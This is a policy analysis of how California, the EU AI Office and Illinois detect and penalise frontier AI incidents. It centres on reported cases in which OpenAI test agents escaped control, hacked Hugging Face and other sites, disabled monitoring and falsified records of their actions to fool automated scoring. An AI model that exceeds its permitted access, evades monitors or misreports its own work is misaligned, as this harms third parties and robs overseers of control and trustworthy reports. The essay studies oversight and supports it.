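OpenAI released further details in stages. A week after its announcement, it said that the agents had used accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more during other tests. Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers and executives were pressing the company hard to publish more. The 26 August report gave the first full account of the warning signs in May and June.

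On the same day, Wijk and colleagues published their own findings. Two of them work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment from it, and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI had said in July that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly looking for clues about how the scoring worked.

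This was much better access than outsiders usually get, but much less than a regulator would need. The investigators concentrated on one week in July. Their scope excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident, the earlier events in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and they did not check OpenAI's report. The company could remove non-public information from their findings, but they wrote that they had disclosed any removal important to their conclusions.

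That autumn, Anthropic and Meta both said that their AI systems had hacked into places they should not have, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. Companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months after they occurred, and CNA reports that they sometimes did so only after independent researchers had discovered them.

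Those discoveries show that voluntary disclosure was incomplete, at least at first. The agents KPBS describes interacted with websites and communicated with each other over the internet, which leaves traces that an outside researcher may come across. But outsiders would not see an agent switch off monitoring inside a company's own network.

### Why SB 53 did not require a report

California's Office of Emergency Services decided that the attack fell below the law's threshold for a report, as Pho wrote in September. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, and the facts don't fit any of them well:

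- **Access to a model's weights.** The agents took credentials, some data and four private code repositories from Hugging Face. Nobody has reported that they took model weights, and the law would also require a death or injury.
- **Harm from a catastrophic risk.** Nothing published suggests harm anywhere near the law's thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.
- **Loss of control.** OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but the law counts this only if it causes death or injury.

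The fourth kind, a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, is the closest match. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had tried to falsify the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts examined, some of these attempts succeeded, though only on a small scale. The law excludes deception in a test meant to provoke it, but OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking.

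On the other hand, whenever the investigators saw agents reason about falsifying records, the agents aimed to fool the automated scoring system, not a person. A developer could argue that this doesn't count as deceiving the developer, or that it doesn't show a higher risk of catastrophe. A reasonable official could probably have decided either way.

A report on the Hugging Face attack would have added little, because SB 53 allows 15 days and OpenAI went public within about a day of making the connection. A report on the earlier events could have been more useful. If the law had covered the server takeover that OpenAI found on 5 July, California's deadline would have been 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and New York's 72-hour deadline would have been 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Officials would still have had to understand the report and persuade OpenAI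 to stop the tests, because SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to stop them.

Both deadlines also start when the developer discovers an incident. In this case, some employees knew about the messages in May, but the leaders who handled the server failure in July did not. A law that covered such events would have to specify whose knowledge counts as discovery. Otherwise, a company that was slow to pass warnings to its leaders would get more time to report.

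### The attorney general's case

At the end of September, California ordered OpenAI to hand over information as part of an ongoing formal investigation, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a joint demand by attorneys general from several states. California was the first to sue over the attacks, filing in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November.

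Bonta's first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it develops and tests models, and that it let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI's models allegedly obtained non-public data from Australian government websites. According to CBS News, he also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and with constant oversight. OpenAI's admission that its monitoring software did not run on these tests may help his claim that it misled the public.

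The second claim is that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, which in California means something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state argues that such tests put companies, public bodies and people online at more risk than their benefit to society can justify. This looks like the harder claim to prove. Hugging Face is one company, so the state has to rely heavily on what agents might do next, and it mentions risks to power grids, hospitals and banks.

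The coverage of the suit mentions no claim under SB 53, and a lawyer would have reasons to prefer the general laws. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own safety framework, but does not directly require it to secure its test environment. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex had already shown how much room there is to argue about the wording of OpenAI's framework. SB 53 also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and the Unfair Competition Law has no such exemption.

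The general laws also let the state ask for more than fines. Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force the company to monitor its tests and secure the environments it runs them in. But no general law specifies what counts as adequate monitoring of an AI agent, so a judge would have to decide that after the event, with experts from both sides.

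The fines would be small unless the court counted thousands of violations. The state asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by both defendants, the total would be $400,000. Under SB 53, 80 violations could have cost up to $80 million. The developer in the earlier example saved $20 million by skipping a test, and the state would have to prove 4,000 violations against both defendants to reach that amount. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in the attack, and if each were a violation by both defendants, the total would be about $88 million. A court order that changed how OpenAI tests its models might well cost the company more than any of these fines.

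### Eighty incidents and a thin reply to the subpoenas

The state says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had discovered.

Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK points out that these are cases the company itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been as minor as an agent opening a website it should not have visited. Without a description of each case, neither the state nor the public can tell how serious they were.

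Bonta complains that OpenAI has not provided those descriptions. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes his allegation that the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He accuses OpenAI of withholding "the full universe of incidents known to the company". The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* quotes his office as saying that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg" and reports that it asked anyone with relevant information to come forward.

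Asking did give the state one of the most damaging facts in the case, the number 80, which came from OpenAI's dealings with the attorney general. But a subpoena works best when officials already know which documents to ask for. Here they were looking for incidents they had never heard of, and they had to depend on OpenAI to decide what counted as an incident.

OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address what its models had done (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He pointed to its detailed technical report, the independent report, stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals. He said that OpenAI had engaged constructively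 with the attorney general's office and would keep doing so, and that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

OpenAI has reasonable grounds for part of this reply. It paused some of its training after the attack, and in late August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold. Other developers have had similar incidents, and California has not sued them. However, TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September his office was also examining Anthropic, so OpenAI may be only the first developer the state sues.

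No court has tested any of these claims, and the case was less than three weeks old in early December. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta defended the suit in his newsletter later in the week he filed it, repeating much of what he had already said.

### Whether voluntary disclosure worked

The best argument for relying on voluntary disclosure is that OpenAI told the public within about a day of linking its agents to the attack, even though no SB 53 report was due. Five weeks later it published a long and often embarrassing account of its mistakes. Volkswagen, by contrast, hid the truth for more than a year after regulators questioned it in 2014.

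By the time OpenAI went public, Hugging Face had announced the break-in and contacted the FBI, and it had evidence that pointed to OpenAI. If OpenAI had kept quiet, it would have run a high risk of exposure, and concealment would have looked much worse than the attack. OpenAI may well have had better reasons for going public than avoiding exposure, but its disclosure is weak evidence of what a developer would do when no outsider has noticed anything.

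The events of May and June are a better guide to that. Agents had reached the internet without permission and taken over a server inside OpenAI, and the public heard about it only after the Hugging Face attack, although OpenAI did tell the maker of the server's software about a security flaw on 6 July. The delay in telling the public may reflect confusion more than secrecy, since the company itself had not understood what was happening. Either way, an authority that depends on the company for its information would be left uninformed. A skipped safety test would be even harder to discover, because it has no victim who might report it to the FBI.

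A lawsuit could make developers less willing to disclose. Bonta's case draws on OpenAI's own publications, including its October report about agents that disabled monitoring and a November research report that found more capable models are harder to supervise. Any incidents OpenAI lists for the state are also possible violations. A cautious lawyer might advise other developers to investigate less and write less down.

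Kaplow and Shavell's model of self-reporting shows when a developer has a financial reason to disclose an incident. Suppose an incident will cost a developer $100 million in fines, legal fees and delays if it discloses, and $150 million if it says nothing and the state finds out. A developer that cares only about money will disclose if it thinks the chance of being found out is above two in three. If the state settled for $30 million with developers that came forward, the same developer would disclose at any chance above one in five. California has no such discount for AI incidents. Full immunity would go too far, because a developer could run careless tests and escape the consequences by publishing a report.

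How much the suit discourages disclosure should also depend on what OpenAI is penalised for. Other developers will have a reason to be more open if the court penalises OpenAI for misleading statements and withholding information, but less open if it penalises OpenAI mainly for incidents the company reported itself. Bonta has alleged both kinds of conduct, and outsiders may find it hard to tell which mattered more, particularly if the case ends in a settlement.

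So far there is little sign that state pressure has silenced OpenAI. On 16 September it published a framework for disclosing incidents, in which it promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". After Bonta's office served the subpoena, OpenAI published both of the reports that he later used against it. But an investigation is a milder threat than a lawsuit, and developers that have had less public attention may find it easier to stay quiet.

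## The European Union's AI Office

California's attorney general complained that OpenAI sent a thin reply to his subpoenas. Under the AI Act, the European Union can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover just for answering an official request incompletely, so it can punish a company for hiding information even if officials can't prove what the company hid.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates many uses of AI and has one chapter on general-purpose models. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission (the EU's executive), enforces that chapter. Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Office could not formally investigate or fine them until 2 August 2026, so for the first year the expected penalty for a breach was zero.

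### Which duties apply during training

The Act places the heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", its term for a danger of large-scale harm. The European Commission's examples include biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate other models, based on evidence such as test results and the number of users. The rules cover anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based.

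| Duty | When it starts |
|---|---|
| Notify the Commission that a model passes 10^25 FLOP | Within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that the model will pass it |
| Test the model, and assess and reduce systemic risks | At the start of the main training run, according to the Commission; others disagree |
| Protect the model and the hardware it runs on | The same |
| Report serious incidents without undue delay | The same |
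| Inform companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training data | On release in the EU |

The first duty should tell the AI Office about a large training run before it ends. California has no equivalent.

The timing of the next three duties is contested because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model's release, except for testing in real-world conditions. Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission still maintains that developers must manage systemic risks from the start of the "large pre-training run" until they retire the model. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told her there was no clear consensus. He described the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when a company puts something on the market.

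The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that four members of the European Parliament argue the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". One of them, Brando Benifei, led the Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that the Act applies from the testing phase if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market.

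This disagreement matters less for a model that later goes on sale in Europe. Once the developer releases it, the AI Office can ask how the developer assessed its risks, and can pursue the developer for any test it failed to run during training. The Office would find it much harder to act on a model that the developer uses only internally or never offers in Europe.

### From a request to a fine

An investigation normally starts with a request for information under Article 91 of the Act. According to Mondaq, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of fines for false answers. The Office can ask for the documents that the Act requires developers to keep, and for any other information it needs to judge whether they have complied.

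Several groups can prompt a request. A company that builds products on someone else's model can complain that the model's developer has broken the rules, though it will rarely know what happened during training. A panel of 60 independent scientists can ask the Commission to seek information. Employees can report through a confidential channel. But the Office's public complaints tool doesn't accept complaints about general-purpose models, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), so a watchdog like the Midas Project would have to raise its concerns informally.

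The Office can evaluate a model under Article 92 if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after the scientific panel has raised an alert. It can use its own staff or outside experts, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. SB 53 gives California no comparable power.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with the rules, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Being shut out of the market could cost more than a fine. A developer that earns a fifth of its $50 billion annual revenue in Europe would lose almost $1.7 billion if it made no sales there for two months, compared with a maximum fine of $1.5 billion.

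The last step is a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters for start-ups like the one in the earlier example, which saved $20 million by skipping a test. A fine of 3% of its revenue would be far less than that saving, while a €15 million fine would be only somewhat less. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its response. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

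The Office has weaker tools for examining what happened inside a company. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Commission reserves the right to interview staff during investigations. Mondaq describes the powers to interview staff and inspect premises as applying to AI systems, such as a chatbot a developer has built on its own model. For the model itself, the Office relies on documents, written answers and access to the model.

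### Fining the answer instead of the breach

European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum fine for four kinds of misconduct:

- breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models
- failing to comply with a request for information, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
- failing to take a measure that the Commission has required
- refusing access to a model for an evaluation.

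Only the first requires the Commission to prove the original breach. For all four, it must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

Consider again the developer with $50 billion in revenue that saved $20 million by skipping a test. If the AI Office asks for the results, the developer can:

- refuse to answer, which is easy to prove, and face a fine of up to $1.5 billion
- admit that it skipped the test, and pay a fine of, say, $100 million
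- invent the results, and face an expected penalty of $75 million if the Office has a 5% chance of discovering the lie and would then impose the maximum.

A developer that cared only about money would lie. But even lying has an expected cost of $75 million, so the developer would have done better to spend $20 million on the test.

This works only if developers expect to be asked. If the Office asked one developer in ten, the expected penalty would fall to $7.5 million, and a developer would save money by skipping the test. The chance of being asked has to exceed about 27%. That should be achievable, since a letter costs little and the Office can send the same questions to every frontier developer.

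The Office also has to be lenient with developers that admit a breach. If it fined them the same $1.5 billion as developers caught lying, they would always do better to lie, because the lie might succeed. If the fine for an admitted breach is $100 million, admitting it costs less on average than lying once the chance of exposing a lie exceeds 6.7%.

The Office still has to detect a lie, but that is probably easier than persuading a court that a developer's precautions were inadequate. To show that an answer was false, the Office needs only to find that it contradicts the developer's records, an earlier answer or the Office's own test of the model. Forging test results would also tend to involve several engineers, any of whom might report it.

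The questions have to be precise, though. A developer asked whether it tested a model thoroughly can say yes and defend the answer. Evasion is much harder if the Office asks for the date of each test, the checkpoint used and the raw results.

Fines for false answers can also apply when the answers concern events before August 2026. If a developer lies in November about what its agents did in May, the lie is a new infringement, whether or not the Commission could have fined the original conduct.

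### The Code of Practice

The AI Act states developers' duties in general terms, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks. Independent experts drafted a more detailed Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last is for models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show in another way that it meets them.

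*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the Code. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework, follow it, and report to the AI Office on each model's risks and safeguards. It also agrees to reassess the risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards if the risks are no longer acceptable. The Code gives developers two to 15 days to report an incident, depending on its type, while the Act requires only that they report "without undue delay".

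These promises give the Office something specific to check. If a signatory's framework includes a test at a certain point in training, the Office can ask for the result. With Meta, it would first have to determine what Meta's own method of compliance requires. The Commission must also consider commitments under the Code when it sets a fine under Article 101.

The Code shares some of the weakness of California's law because developers still choose many of their own tests and risk limits. Article 91 would help in a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, because the AI Office could demand the results of OpenAI's autonomy tests and, if they were inadequate, run tests itself. But the AI Office would still have to interpret an ambiguous sentence in OpenAI's own framework.

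Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act's reliance on self-regulation could weaken its constraints on AI agents because it leaves developers so much discretion. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that several European advocacy groups wrote to EU leaders in November 2026. The groups said that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, publishes the newsletter.

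### What the AI Office has asked so far

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. (Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but the news site Euractiv had already reported them on the 26th.)

One set of requests concerned safety and security. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. The other set, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*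 reported that many developers had published little or nothing about their data. The Commission did not name the recipients, but they included Chinese companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

The August questions dealt with developers' general practices, so they were a poor way of finding particular incidents. For those, the Office relied on the duty to report. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to

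- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

OpenAI told the Office about the Hugging Face attack. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required this report but might not require one for future incidents.

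In September, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it couldn't confirm the allegation about the flaw. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The company also filed no report when its agents turned a German-language website into an improvised message board.

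Soares said the Act required the RubyGems report. Euractiv was more cautious, noting that the Act doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be to require one. Either way, the Office could hardly challenge OpenAI's judgement about an incident without knowing it had happened. The Commission published a template for these reports and said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes. That may reassure some lawyers, but it doesn't promise the lower fine that Kaplow and Shavell's model suggests a developer would want.

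On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved, where the incidents had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. Uuk adds that the Commission asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Virkkunen said the companies had answered the earlier requests and the Office was analysing the replies. She said the companies had also filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

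Her last point limits what any request can achieve. Still, the power to fine companies for negligent answers should encourage them to search their logs before they reply. By early December, the Commission had announced no formal proceedings or fines against a model developer under these rules.

### Who told Brussels about Hugging Face

According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Benifei complained in the summer that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from "a company blog post". Commission officials gave a different account on 31 July, saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them privately about their incidents before going public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

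The officials were in a better position to know, and later reports support their claim that OpenAI notified the Office. But OpenAI went public within about a day of learning that its agents were responsible, so the Commission can't have had much warning. Benifei was probably wrong about the blog post but right that the EU depended on the company. The Office had no independent way of discovering the attack, and its power to demand information would not take effect for almost two weeks.

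Benifei wants the Office to use its powers more actively. He told Soares that it can already get access to models, run independent evaluations and recall dangerous models from the EU market, but needs more money, expertise and political support.

### Staff, American pressure and dialogue

Reports of the Office's size vary. A Commission official told Soares in July that it had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. In October, The New Indian Express put the total at about 125. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. AP reported that 38 more people would join the Office, but according to Soares, the Commission had only proposed adding them, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

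Seventy people could supervise five or six frontier developers fairly closely, but not every company that received the August requests. Chloé Touzet of the advocacy group SaferAI argued that the Office should concentrate on the most capable models. A lack of expertise may limit the Office more than a lack of staff, because it needs people who can tell from a technical document what a developer has left out. The scientific panel should help, as should Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who is the Office's lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

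The EU's access to models could also depend on the US government. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos after American export control orders, and an EU official admitted that the same thing could happen again. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that refuses access, but it would be hard to blame a company for obeying its own government.

The American government might also retaliate against fines. In July, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". A 3% fine on a developer with $50 billion in revenue would be larger than Google's. If developers expect the Commission to avoid a confrontation, they will expect a penalty far below the legal maximum. But the Google decision shows that the Commission sometimes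 fines American companies despite this risk, and Virkkunen has promised to keep enforcing the AI Act (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

The Commission's preference for dialogue may be a bigger obstacle than its fear of Washington. An official told Soares that the Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers, and Mätzler described its approach before August as very cooperative. Informal contact helps while both sides are learning how the rules work, because engineers will often explain a problem more freely in a meeting than in a letter their lawyers have checked.

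Article 101 penalises false information only when it is given in response to a formal request, so a developer that misleads officials in an informal meeting doesn't risk that fine. Virkkunen said the Commission had not sent the August safety questions to every developer because it was already in close dialogue with some of them. According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a formal request gets a second one before it risks a fine for not answering. The Office could keep talking to developers and still put its most important questions in a formal request, as it did in November.

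## Illinois's required audits

From 2028, Illinois will require every large developer to hire an outside auditor to check what it did, whether or not officials suspect anything. In the EU, the AI Office has to decide to ask a developer what it did. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the audit as a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York, which don't require audits.

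Most of the rest of Illinois's law closely follows California's and New York's. The same large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, as in New York. Illinois also copied California's narrow definition of these incidents, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face might again go unreported.

### What the law requires of the auditor

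The first audits are due on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards".

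Nobody has yet agreed on such standards for AI safety. In a newspaper column, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) objected that the law describes a profession that does not exist. They also noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had backed the law.

The auditor checks whether the developer published its framework and followed it, issued its release reports, sent the state its summaries of risks from internal use, and avoided misleading statements. The auditor has to examine incident reporting only as far as the developer's framework covers it, because a different section of the Act deals with such reporting. The developer must provide everything "reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of its public documents, but it may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.

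At the end of the audit, the auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls (its procedures for making sure that staff follow the rules). The auditor must also explain in the report its methods and the kind of information it reviewed.

Only the developer is sure to receive the full report. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Even if officials ask for the report, the developer may redact it, on the same grounds and with the same duty to explain as in California. The developer must keep the full version as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward, so the attorney general could try to obtain it in a lawsuit. But officials would need a reason to sue, and that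 reason might be in the redacted passages.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply to failing to get an audit, breaching the framework or making a misleading statement about following it. The ban on misleading statements may also apply to lies told to the auditor, because it is not limited to public statements.

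The audit should make violations much easier to detect, but a $1 million fine still wouldn't deter the developer in the earlier example, which saved $20 million by skipping a test. The business it could lose from a damaged reputation may matter more. Suppose that without an audit, there is a 5% chance that both the state and the public learn of the skipped test. A developer motivated only by money would then run the test only if exposure would cost it more than $399 million in lost business. If the audit raises the chance to 60%, that threshold falls to about $32 million.

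A developer could also refuse to hire an auditor. This would cost it at most $1 million in the first year and $3 million in each later year, which may well be less than the price of a thorough audit. But everyone would notice the missing report, so a well-known company probably wouldn't do this unless it had something worse to hide.

### Checking a single promise

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each frontier model for dangerous knowledge of biology after every quarter of the model's training run. If it carries out five runs in a year, it must run 20 tests. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists the kinds of information that internal auditors might use, from written policies and staff interviews to logs and code. An outside auditor would need much the same information.

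| Evidence | What it helps to establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Every version of the framework, with dates | Which tests the developer owed | Whether it ran them |
| Records of all jobs on the developer's chips | How many runs there were, and when each reached a test point | Runs on chips missing from the records |
| Test logs showing the time, the checkpoint and the model's raw answers | That staff tested that checkpoint on that day | Whether somebody forged the log |
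| The saved checkpoint and the test software | Whether the reported score is accurate | When the developer first ran the test |
| Interviews with testers and managers | Whether the results reached people who could stop the run | Whether staff felt free to speak |
| Minutes and records of decisions | Whether the developer responded as it had promised | Reasons that nobody wrote down |

The auditor should start with the chip records rather than the developer's list of tests. If the developer left a whole run off its list, every listed test could be genuine and the auditor would still miss four tests that were never done on that run. Chip records also help expose forged logs, because testing a large model takes computing time. If a log describes a test on 3 March but the chip records show no suitable job that day, the discrepancy needs an explanation.

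With so few tests, the auditor has little reason to rely on a sample. If the developer skipped two of the 20 and the auditor checked five at random, the auditor would have a 45% chance of finding a skipped test. Checking ten would raise that to 76%, and checking all 20 would make it certain, provided the records hadn't been falsified.

Repeating a test shows whether the developer reported the right score. Results vary a little between runs because models answer with some randomness. On a test with 200 questions, chance alone would rarely move a score of 30% by more than about nine percentage points. If the auditor gets 60% from what should be the same checkpoint, the developer gave the auditor the wrong model, used a weaker version of the test or misreported the result.

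The auditor can't draw a firm conclusion if the evidence is gone. The Act doesn't require developers to keep training logs or checkpoints, and an annual audit might begin ten months after the test was due. If the developer kept a checkpoint but no log, repeating the test wouldn't show that anyone had run it on time. If the developer kept neither, the auditor could only report that it couldn't confirm that the test was run, and criticise the company's controls for that reason. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before 2028. This would be a good way to find out which records they are failing to keep.

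The auditor cannot tell from any of this whether the test was good. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results meaningful outside the settings in which researchers tested the model. A developer might therefore keep its promise and still miss a dangerous ability.

### How much an audit can prove

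Illinois requires audits of whether a developer follows its safety framework, but not of whether the framework is adequate. If a developer promises one easy test a year and runs it, the auditor should find that it complied. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) drew the same distinction, and proposed that outsiders check whether companies follow their frameworks because this is often unclear.

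Audits differ in how much the auditors take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to make this clear to readers of an audit report. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on the company's statements and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. At higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organisation, including its chips, its security and how its managers make decisions. They could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level.

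The first level matched the best existing practice in January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They think the third and fourth aren't feasible yet, for technical and organisational reasons. So for now, an auditor can probably catch a developer that forgot a test or misread its own framework, but can't promise to catch one that deliberately deceives it.

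Financial auditors have far more practice than AI auditors and still miss deliberate fraud. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts before the company collapsed in 2001, and EY approved Wirecard's for years before €1.9 billion turned out to be missing in 2020. AI auditors can rerun a test on a saved model, whereas financial auditors can't repeat a past sale to check it. But the people AI auditors examine know far more about the technology than they do, and could use AI to write convincing false records.

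The Illinois law doesn't specify a level of assurance. One auditor might read the developer's documents and interview a few managers, while another might spend months comparing logs with chip records, and both could report that the developer had substantially complied. Readers could tell the two audits apart only by the report's methods section, which the developer might have redacted.

Brundage and colleagues have some stake in the answer, since several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies and would benefit from more demand for audits. This makes their admission that the two highest levels are out of reach more persuasive.

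Developers and auditors argue most about access to the model itself. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure how much this access helps. They trained small neural networks to do an auditor's job and varied how much of the audited model's internal workings each network could see, how many queries it could make, and how large it was. A model's internal workings are the layers of calculation between the input and the reply, and an ordinary user sees only the reply.

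| Task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger auditing network |
| Detect when a developer passes off the model's response to a different input as its real answer | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to the internal layers, especially the early ones |
| Detect lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to the first internal layer |

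So for some tasks, a developer that refuses to show the model's internals could compensate by allowing more queries. More access did not always help with kinds of lie that were absent from the auditing network's training data, but a larger network did help. Access was decisive in the second task, which is the most relevant to a dishonest developer.

These results come from laboratory experiments in which the researchers already knew the right answers. The models in the first two tasks were tiny compared with a frontier model. More importantly, the experiments did not cover logs and documents, which an auditor needs to find out whether a test took place. Goyal and colleagues suggest that others could extend the method to these records.

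### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some developers have allowed outside assessments before a law required them. In March 2026, a staff member of the non-profit METR spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the software Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. In an embedded assessment, outsiders get much the same access as an employee to the developer's internal systems, staff and documents.

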